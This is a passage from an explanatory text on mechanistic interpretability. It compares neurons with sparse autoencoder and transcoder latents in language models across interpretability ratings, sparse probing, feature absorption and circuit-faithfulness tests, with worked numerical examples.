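Ye and colleagues tested whether latents would keep their advantage if neurons were evaluated in the same way. They used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, on five language models, and report their main results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3.1-8B. The public SAEs they used had about 16,000 and 32,000 latents. For the automated score, GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit and then labelled 14 new texts as activating it or not. The table gives the average share of correct labels. The last row is for the neurons of an untrained network with random weights.

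| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Top-k neurons (*k* = 10) | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Raw neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Raw neurons, random network | 0.679 | 0.656 |

SAE latents score about 0.07 higher than raw neurons in both models, a difference of one text in 14. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes about 85 per cent of that gap, leaving a difference of 0.01, or one text in 100. Ye and colleagues report margins of error of around 0.25 either way for these scores, far too wide to confirm the remaining difference between latents and top-k neurons. They still describe the SAEs' advantage on this test as small but consistent.

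The absolute scores are less impressive than they look because, according to Ye and colleagues, exactly two of the 14 texts activate the unit. A judge who always answered no would be right on the other 12 and score 0.857, higher than any average in the table. Picking two texts at random would score 0.755 on average. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than an absolute score such as 78 per cent for latents.

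For the human rating, Ye and colleagues drew 50 units of each kind from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, shuffled all 200 and hid their origin. One author, the only annotator, read the ten texts that activated each unit most and put the unit into one of three groups. Two of the groups were conceptual units, which respond to something like a topic or a sentiment, and superficial units, which respond to a surface pattern such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

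| Units | Conceptual | Superficial | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Raw neurons | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Top-k neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Transcoder latents | 11 | 16 | 23 |

Almost equal numbers of the sampled SAE latents, raw neurons and top-k neurons are conceptual, but samples of 50 could easily miss a real difference. Nine out of 50 is compatible with a true share of about 10 to 31 per cent. The transcoder has the most interpretable units, mainly because it has more superficial ones.

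The blinding also worked less well for raw neurons. After studying some labelled examples, an annotator tried to guess each unit's source and identified 86 per cent of the raw neurons correctly, because their activations tend to be small and highly variable. For the other three kinds, the guesses were right 13 to 28 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, so the comparison between top-k neurons and latents was better blinded. Bricken and colleagues' rater may have had a similar clue, because the neurons in their model were active far more often than the latents.

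Both human raters found that most neurons made no sense, but they disagreed about latents. Bricken and colleagues' rater found the typical latent highly interpretable, while Ye and colleagues' annotator could not interpret 70 per cent of the SAE latents. The models differ greatly in size, and one SAE was trained on the MLP activations and the other on the MLP output. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. The good ratings from the one-layer model may not hold for every SAE.

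### Higher scores from sparsity alone

The top-k rule does not change a neuron's weights, so top-k neurons score higher only because weaker activations are ignored. A raw neuron in these models is almost never exactly zero, so a judge asked whether it is active on a text has no clear criterion. Under the rule, a neuron counts as active only when it is among the ten strongest, which happens rarely and for more recognisable reasons.

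This affects any comparison between raw neurons and latents, because latents are sparse by design. In Bricken and colleagues' random excerpts, latents were zero on 88 per cent of tokens and neurons on 54 per cent. Some of the latents' lead could therefore come from their sparsity rather than from the directions they represent. Ye and colleagues' choice of *k* favours the neurons instead, since their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have about 100 active latents per token. A comparison with 100 active neurons would be fairer and might widen the latents' lead.

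Sparsity doesn't make a neuron monosemantic, though. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Suppose each text has one of four equally common properties, A, B, C or D, and each property determines a different next token. A language model's usual training loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

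If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the layer is as sparse as possible. SAEs avoid this particular pressure because their loss is the squared error of a reconstruction.

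### Scores from random networks

The random networks in Ye and colleagues' table score lower than the trained ones, but not always by much. In Gemma-2-2B, training raises the score of raw neurons by 0.031, half as much as the top-k rule does. In Llama-3.1-8B, training raises it by 0.095 and the top-k rule by 0.056. The table has no row for top-k neurons or SAE latents from a random network, so it doesn't show how much of their higher scores would remain without training.

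Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control for SAEs in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Latents from random transformers got automated scores similar to those from trained ones, so an SAE can evidently find describable patterns even in the activations of an untrained transformer.

Bricken and colleagues had seen a more striking version of this in 2023, when they shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. The latents of the shuffled model had a higher median automated score than those of the real one.

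They traced this to latents that respond to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Even random weights turn different tokens into different vectors, so an SAE can give a common token its own latent even if the model was never trained. Such a latent is very easy to describe and predict. The shuffled model had more of them, and even their weakest activations were on the same token. Among the remaining latents, those of the real model scored higher than those of the shuffled model, which did about as well as polysemantic neurons.

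The shuffled model also did no better than guessing on the test that used next tokens, with a median of 50 per cent. Human raters scored the real model higher too, partly because the rubric includes points for sensible effects on the next token.

These controls leave some of the case for latents intact. A good description of when a latent fires may reflect only the text, but the 74 per cent on next tokens depends on weights the model learned. The controls undermine the average automated score as evidence on its own, because an SAE can raise it by adding single-token latents. This may partly explain the transcoder's good results in Ye and colleagues' study, where 16 of its 27 interpretable latents were superficial.

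### The strongest activations and the full range

Judging a unit by its strongest activations can mislead raters of text, as it can with images. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons, so using learned directions doesn't by itself avoid the problem. A rater who sees only the strongest activations from one dataset may confidently choose a label that fits only that dataset.

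Latents are also harder to interpret at lower activations. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent's weak activations fit its interpretation less well than its strong ones, possibly because the latent's direction is at a slight angle to a better one. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. This change is milder than a neuron's switch from citations to Korean, but they chose the latent because it was easy to interpret, so it may not be typical.

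A researcher can also test a label by writing text to check it. Templeton and colleagues tested a latent that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python code. It also fired on division by zero and on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, but not when the misspelling appeared in English directions for a walk. They concluded that the latent responds to errors in code, though someone who had seen only the first example might have called it a typo detector.

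Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sort test to compare neurons with transcoder latents in both parts of the range. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is given ten excerpts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then has to match an eleventh excerpt to one of the two units. Guessing would be right half the time. The test doesn't use written descriptions of the units, so a poor description can't lower a unit's score. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 500 trials for each setting on a layer of Gemma 3 4B and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

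In one version, the ten excerpts were those with the highest activations, and neurons did about as well as latents. The other version divided each unit's excerpts by activation into ten equal groups and drew one from each. Neurons then did clearly worse than latents, especially at larger values of *k*, which included weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters, so they are a mixture of meanings and not just noise.

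Even at the top of the range, the result doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. Suppose a unit responds to five unrelated things equally often. Ten random excerpts will include at least one of the same kind as the eleventh 89 per cent of the time, so the judge can usually match it. With 20 unrelated things, the figure drops to 40 per cent. The test is therefore good at detecting units with many meanings but often misses those with only a few. Also, no human checked the judge's decisions.

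The sort test suggests that the human ratings disagree partly because the studies sampled excerpts differently. Bricken and colleagues drew excerpts from the whole range of activations and found a large advantage for latents over neurons. Ye and colleagues showed their annotator only the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly and found almost no advantage for SAE latents. Sampling cannot be the only reason, because the annotator also found most of the latents uninterpretable from their strongest texts.

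A researcher who studies only strong activations thus loses little by using neurons, provided that weaker activations can be ignored. Ignoring them is often reasonable for a single unit, since a larger activation usually has a larger effect on the output. But a layer has thousands of weakly active neurons, and their contributions add up. In the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Ye and colleagues tested, the ten strongest neurons account for only 16 per cent of the variance of the MLP output, compared with 70 per cent for the SAE.

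## Testing units as classifiers of known concepts

A rater starts with a unit and looks for a concept that fits it. Researchers can also start with a concept, label examples of it, and search for a unit that separates those examples from other text. This tests whether a unit is a "feature" in the concept sense of the word. It also measures recall, because the labeled examples include those on which the unit does not activate.

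### Sparse probing

The usual method is sparse probing, which trains a linear probe on only a few units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied it to the MLP neurons of language models. A simple version has five steps:

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, and label them.
2. Run the model on each text and record every unit's activation, either at one chosen token or averaged over the text.
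3. For each unit, compare the mean activation on the two groups of texts, and keep the *k* units with the largest difference.
4. Train a probe on those *k* units, usually by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability.
5. Test the probe on new texts.

With *k* = 1, the probe amounts to a threshold on a single unit, so its score shows how well that unit classifies the concept on the test texts. Gurnee and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

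$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A unit with 90 per cent precision and 9 per cent recall has an F1 of 0.16.

Other studies use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC needs no threshold and, unlike F1, doesn't change if the concept becomes rarer.

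The result depends heavily on which texts without the concept are in the test. Suppose a researcher is looking for a unit that responds to politicians. If the other texts are all names of people who aren't politicians, a unit that responds to anything political will pass, because the test never includes the name of a party. If the other texts are random tokens, a unit that responds to any person will pass, because few random tokens refer to people.

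### Neurons that pass a probe

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 concepts in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some single neurons classified concepts very well. One responded to French text, and another to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The researchers think these neurons are probably monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

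Precision and recall help researchers correct a neuron's label. A neuron found by probing for passive verbs had high recall but low precision, because it also fired on neighbouring prepositions. Another, found by probing for verbs, had the opposite problem, because it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches the grammatical category the researchers probed for, though both follow a recognisable pattern.

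A unit can have a high F1 for a concept and still be mislabeled. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

The most striking failures involved two-word phrases. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 phrases whose meaning differs from that of their separate words, such as "social security", and looked for neurons that fire on the whole phrase but not on either word in another combination. Many neurons did this almost perfectly. On more varied text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

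The layer can still identify the phrase "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all respond to it but otherwise respond to different things. Adding the three neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed, as expected if the phrase is in superposition.

Better probe results with several neurons than with one don't always indicate superposition, though. A model could detect living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe on any one of these neurons would do badly and a probe on all three would do well, even if each neuron were monosemantic.

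### The Arabic-script latent

Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested whether a latent in their one-layer model detected Arabic script. They used an automatic rule to decide which text was Arabic, then examined the latent's specificity (here, whether it fires only on Arabic) and sensitivity (whether it fires on all Arabic).

Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share was 98 per cent at the latent's strongest activations and about 25 per cent at its weakest. The latent did less well on sensitivity, as its activations had a correlation of 0.74 with the rule's output, though that figure also reflects any mistakes in the rule.

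To check that the latent was not just a copy of a good neuron, they looked at the neuron whose activations correlated most with the latent's. It responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. The latent is clearly the better classifier for this concept. But Bricken and colleagues chose it for a detailed case study, so this example doesn't show how often latents outperform neurons.

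### Latents compared with ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collecting 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each task, they trained probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents from Gemma-2-9B and compared them with standard methods, including logistic regression, that use the model's raw activations.

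Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation texts, and uses it on the test texts. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved test performance. Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would have favoured the SAEs, since some probes would do well by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated user picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding a method can lower performance if it does well on the validation texts by chance.

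They expected latents to help more when data are poor, because a probe that uses a small set of meaningful units should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

SAE probes also generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, probes trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences were tested on sentences in another language. The eight latents most associated with the phrase included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Using only the latent that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024, so irrelevant latents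 were part of the problem.

These results do not show that neurons are better than latents. The logistic regression baseline could use every coordinate of the activation vector, so it could learn any direction, whereas the SAE probe could use only a limited set of latents. SAEs are also meant to find concepts that nobody thought to label, which no test with labels chosen in advance can measure. Still, if latents closely matched the model's own concepts, they should help at least when there are few training examples.

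Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same 113 tasks to compare neurons with transcoder latents. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all nine pairings of a model with a transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged 0.877 and the best single latent 0.849. The neuron scored higher on 70 tasks and the latent on 18, with 25 ties. With 16 units per probe, the averages were closer, at 0.919 for neurons and 0.907 for latents. All these scores are somewhat too high because they chose the best layer for each task using the test results.

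Part of the neurons' advantage may come from how the AUC is calculated when activations tie at zero. Suppose a latent fires on 60 per cent of the texts with a concept and on no others. Its precision is perfect, but on the remaining 40 per cent it ties at zero with every text that lacks the concept, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A neuron that is never exactly zero can score higher if its weak activations tend to be slightly stronger on texts with the concept, even if it has no clear on and off states. It is unclear how far this applies here, because Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the neurons as sparsified in one place and as dense in another.

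### What an untrained network can already do

Ye and colleagues included sparse probing in their comparison of neurons and latents. The table gives the probes' average accuracy in one middle layer of each model.

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | not tested |
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Raw neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Top-k neurons (*k* = 10) | 0.768 | 0.832 |
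| Raw neurons, random network | 0.798 | 0.837 |

SAE latents score 0.019 higher than raw neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 0.003 higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The margins of error are about ±0.1 or more, so neither gap is strong evidence of a real difference. The top-k rule raised the neurons' interpretability ratings, but it lowers their scores here because a probe can use the weak activations that the rule removes.

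Training improves the scores very little. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons from the random network score 0.798, only 0.029 below the trained neurons and 0.048 below the SAE latents. If guessing would score 0.5, the random neurons achieve 86 per cent of the latents' lead over guessing. Top-k neurons from the trained models score slightly lower than raw neurons from the random ones.

An untrained network can do this by responding to single words. If reviews that contain "terrible" are usually negative, a neuron that happens to respond to "terrible" will help detect negative reviews, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may pick up unintended signals of this kind. A score of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that a trained unit represents the concept. A stronger test would use texts that can't be classified from single words.

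### Splitting and absorption

A latent that passes a probing test can still miss some instances of the concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with a concept that is easy to label, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word itself. They then looked for SAE latents that classified words by the same letters.

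Sometimes two latents shared a letter. One SAE had a latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which a wider or sparser SAE has several specific latents where another SAE has one general latent. Chanin and colleagues count a split when adding one more latent to a sparse probe raises its F1 by more than 0.03. They don't consider splitting a serious problem, since a researcher can easily recognise both latents and use them together.

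Absorption is harder to notice. Another latent looked like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder vector included a small component in the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as the "starts with S" latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, setting the "short" latent to zero no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

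The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1). Most words with S then have the activation (1, 0), while the word "short" has (1, 1), because it also starts with S. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both activations perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder of the S latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
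| Decoder of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latent activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty. The encoder vector (1, −1) keeps the S latent inactive on "short", because its dot product is 0 with "short" and 1 with other S words. The latent then detects a strange concept, words that start with S except "short". Its strongest activations would all be on S words, so they would not reveal the exception.

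Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy experiment with four known properties, each represented by a direction perpendicular to the others. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE gave each its own latent. When one property occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general property into the latent for the specific one. Most useful concepts are general in this sense, since every instance of deception or bias is also an instance of something more specific. A latent for deception could therefore miss some kinds of deception entirely.

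To measure absorption in real SAEs, they looked for words that the linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires only weakly, so the true rate is probably higher.

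### An absorption score near zero

Ye and colleagues used a later version of the measure, which calculates the absorbing units' share of the combined contribution that they and the main units make to the letter's direction. Lower scores are better. If the main units contribute 3 and the absorbing units 1, the score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the S latent is inactive and the "short" latent makes the whole contribution, the score is 1. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents average 0.087, transcoder latents 0.025 and neurons 0.000. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAE latents average 0.097 and neurons 0.000.

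Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons are less redundant than latents and divide simple concepts less. One plausible reason is that a language model's training does not normally penalize having two neurons active at once, so a general neuron can stay active when a more specific one fires. But the lack of a penalty would remove only one cause of low recall, and it doesn't guarantee that a general neuron for the letter exists.

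An absorption score can also be near zero if no neuron tracks the letter. Suppose the information that a word starts with S is spread over 500 neurons, each contributing a little. Then no neuron detects S cleanly but misses some words, and no single neuron takes over on "short". Chanin and colleagues' original rule would give zero absorption because no neuron stands out. The later score has a similar limitation because it compares the contributions of chosen units without checking how well they classify the letter.

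The random networks support this more cautious reading. Their neurons score 0.007 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.002 in Llama-3.1-8B, although they are untrained, so a near-zero score is not by itself evidence of a good representation. Trained neurons don't always score near zero. In the smallest Pythia model that Ye and colleagues tested, which has 2,048 neurons per layer, they average 0.060.

Ye and colleagues don't report F1 scores for the best neuron for each letter, so the neurons' low absorption is hard to interpret. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. If the best neurons for most letters passed the same threshold, their low absorption would be a real advantage over latents. If they failed it, there would be little for another neuron to absorb.

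### The phrase test

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that the few probing tasks on which latents beat neurons were consistently those that involve detecting a two-word phrase. They expanded these into a test with 1,500 phrases from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. For each phrase, half of the 3,200 examples contained it, a quarter contained the second word without the first before it, and a quarter contained the first word followed by something else.

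Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean probe AUC of 0.988 for neurons, but their detailed results for Gemma 3 4B show scores this high only for probes that use eight neurons. Single neurons averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and single transcoder latents averaged between 0.96 and 0.99.

They then took the best single unit for each phrase from the first six layers and found the text in FineWeb that activated it most. This text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for the transcoder and 0.0 per cent for neurons. The neurons could distinguish "social security" from "social media" and "national security", but other text activated them more strongly.

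A unit can pass a probe without representing the concept, because the probe tests only the alternatives in its dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on "social security", 1 on either word in another combination, and 9 on an unrelated phrase. If the dataset omits the unrelated phrase, the neuron has a perfect AUC of 1.

The dataset also makes the phrase far more common than it is in ordinary text. Shabalin and Piotrowski included phrases that occur as rarely as three times per million tokens. A neuron that scores almost perfectly on the probe's dataset could therefore still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, like AlexNet's Monarch unit.

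Checking only the strongest activation is strict in one respect, because it can fail a neuron whose meaning is clear. A neuron for government benefits would fail if it responded most to "Medicaid" and slightly less to "social security". The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues added together would probably fail individually too, although their sum identifies the phrase. The result shows that single neurons are not dedicated to these phrases, but the layer may still represent them. More neurons may help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which divides most of each MLP into 128 smaller networks with about 90,000 neurons in total, reached 20.1 per cent.

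Latents can fail in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on Qwen 3 4B, one with the ordinary top-k method and the other with a Matryoshka loss, which also trains smaller subsets of the latents to predict the MLP's output on their own. The two had similar AUCs, but the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase for 21.7 per cent of phrases with the Matryoshka transcoder and only 2.6 per cent with the ordinary one.

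## Causal tests: which units carry the model's computation

A unit can pass a probing test even if the rest of the model never uses it. Researchers therefore test which units affect the output by changing activations while the model runs. In early experiments of this kind, latents did much better than neurons. Much of that advantage came from how researchers set up the comparison, although neurons still do worse on some tests.

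### Circuits and how researchers grade them

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units, and its edges are one unit's effects on another. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes, since it may have a different role at each.

For example, a model that reads "The parents" should continue with "are" rather than "is". Researchers measure this preference with the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

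To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off every unit outside it. In mean ablation, they do this by setting each unit to its average activation over a dataset, which removes its information about the particular input. They use the average rather than zero because a unit may hardly ever take the value zero. Mean ablation cannot detect the contribution of a unit that has the same value on every input, because replacing that value with its average changes nothing.

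Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $m(\bar{C})$ the average when everything except the circuit does. $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the value when every node is ablated. Arora and colleagues use two standard scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

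Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.8, the completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2. Despite its name, completeness should be low, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Both scores are necessary because a model may contain backups. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "are", a circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other neuron still produces "are" when the first is ablated. The scores are also ratios of averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can still have a faithfulness of 1.

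### The early case for latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE latents and from neurons, and needed far fewer latents than neurons to reach the same faithfulness. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with either transcoders or thresholded neurons. The neurons again did worse, both at reconstructing the MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions.

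Arora and colleagues object to both comparisons. The "neurons" in the earlier circuit work were coordinates of the MLP output, which has no privileged basis. Ameisen and colleagues tested real neurons, but only after discarding the weaker activations. They did not report results from running their circuit-tracing method on neurons instead of latents.

### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

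To make a fairer comparison, Arora and colleagues used the same benchmark as Marks and colleagues. It has four types of sentence in which the verb must agree with the subject, including some with a distracting noun between the two, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence has a counterfactual partner that changes the number of the subject and therefore the correct verb. For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

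The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the SAEs were public, with about 32,000 latents per layer. Circuits of latents could also include error nodes, which contain whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This probably helps the latent circuits, because error nodes can supply information that no latent carries.

An attribution score estimates each node's effect on the logit difference, and each circuit consists of the *k* nodes with the highest scores. Circuits made from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality made from coordinates of the MLP output.

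The choice of axes can change how many nodes a circuit needs. For example, if changing "parent" to "parents" raises one neuron's activation by 2, and the logit difference rises by 1 per unit of activation, that neuron accounts for an effect of 2. If we rotate the space so that the neuron's axis spreads equally over four new coordinates, each coordinate rises by 1, and the logit difference rises by 0.5 per unit of each coordinate. Each coordinate then accounts for an effect of 0.5. The total is still 2, but the circuit needs four nodes instead of one.

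The measured scores are consistent with this. Scores for MLP activations varied more and had more extreme values, so a few nodes could account for most of the effect. The top-scoring coordinates of the MLP output were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the top-scoring neurons were distributed more evenly across the model.

### A better attribution rule

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the way they calculated the attribution scores.

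Ablating a neuron and running the model again measures its effect directly, but Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position, and each would need its own run. Attribution methods instead use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the difference changes as the activation changes. If an activation is 3 on "parents" and 1 on "parent", and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

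This works well only if the gradient stays about the same between the two activations. Integrated gradients, the method in the first experiment, averages the gradient over several steps between them. It took ten backward passes through the model, and earlier work had found its estimates noisy in deep networks.

The alternative is relevance patching, or RelP, which Arora's group and Jafari and colleagues developed at about the same time in 2025. For an input $x$ and its counterfactual partner $x'$, the score of a node $v$ is

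$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v},$$

where the gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on $x$, but it treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants when calculating gradients. It fixes the pattern that decides which tokens the attention block reads from, and the number by which each normalisation step divides.

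RelP treats the MLP's nonlinearity in a similar way. Swish multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of −1.28, the factor is about 0.22 and the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, so the gradient is zero, and multiplying input by gradient would attribute none of the output to this step. RelP keeps the factor fixed at 0.22, so multiplying it by the input gives the correct −0.28.

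RelP also halves the gradients at the product in a gated MLP, because otherwise credit would double every time it passed through an MLP. Suppose the gate side is 3 and the up side is 2, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each side by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the gate side and 2 × 3 = 6 for the up side, a total of 12. With the gradients halved, the two contributions add up to 6.

With RelP, which needs only one backward pass, circuits of about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about the same as circuits of SAE latents. RelP slightly improved the latent circuits when the SAEs were trained on the MLP output, but not when they were trained on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy of the model only to choose the nodes and tested the circuits in the original model, so the simplification did not produce the good scores.

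MLP activations kept their large advantage over MLP outputs when Arora and colleagues found circuits without counterfactual partners and when they set ablated nodes to zero instead of the mean. The activations also did about as well as latents in two Gemma 2 models. But all these results concern one grammatical skill in short sentences with a fixed pattern.

A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues also removed edges, they needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to recover more than 80 per cent faithfulness. Some of these neurons are easy to understand, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others are less clear. One has an automatic label about chemical production for its positive activations and another about French words, including "pourrait" and "va", for its negative ones. Those two words are third-person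 singular verb forms, so the second label fits the task, but a reader has to notice the grammar to see this.

### From Dallas to Austin

The next experiment tested whether neuron circuits could reveal steps of reasoning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had used cross-layer transcoders to study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A cross-layer transcoder's latents read from one layer and can write to the outputs of several later ones. The model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin.

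Arora and colleagues traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They had no counterfactual sentence this time, so they compared each activation with zero. With this baseline, neurons that are always active can score highly. The researchers removed 12 such neurons by hand because these neurons appeared in every circuit.

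The resulting circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital", in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
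| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts where the name of a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", among others |

To check these roles, they multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any of the six groups except the "state" group could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

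The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with a different kind of unit. This agreement is impressive but not fully independent, since Arora and colleagues knew the earlier categories when they sorted the neurons. They also chose less than a tenth of the circuit for the groups, which leaves the role of the rest unexplained. A factor of −4 reverses an activation's sign and quadruples its size, which may never happen in normal use. Applying the same factors to random groups of neurons would show how specific the effects are.

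Arora and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 50 questions about state capitals. They multiplied a single neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2, which is a much milder change. The neuron belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its label mentions the word "is" in statements about capitals. On more than half of the questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This is good evidence that the neuron takes part in the second step, from the state to its capital. The switch failed on some questions, so the neuron may not be the only one involved.

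Arora and colleagues also examined neurons in a study of addition, using 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they found a neuron whose attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the rest, with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. (An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because reversing the scores converts one to the other.) The test combines a human concept, the last digit, with a causal measure, the neuron's estimated effect on the answer, instead of relying on the neuron's activation alone.

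### How much a circuit proves

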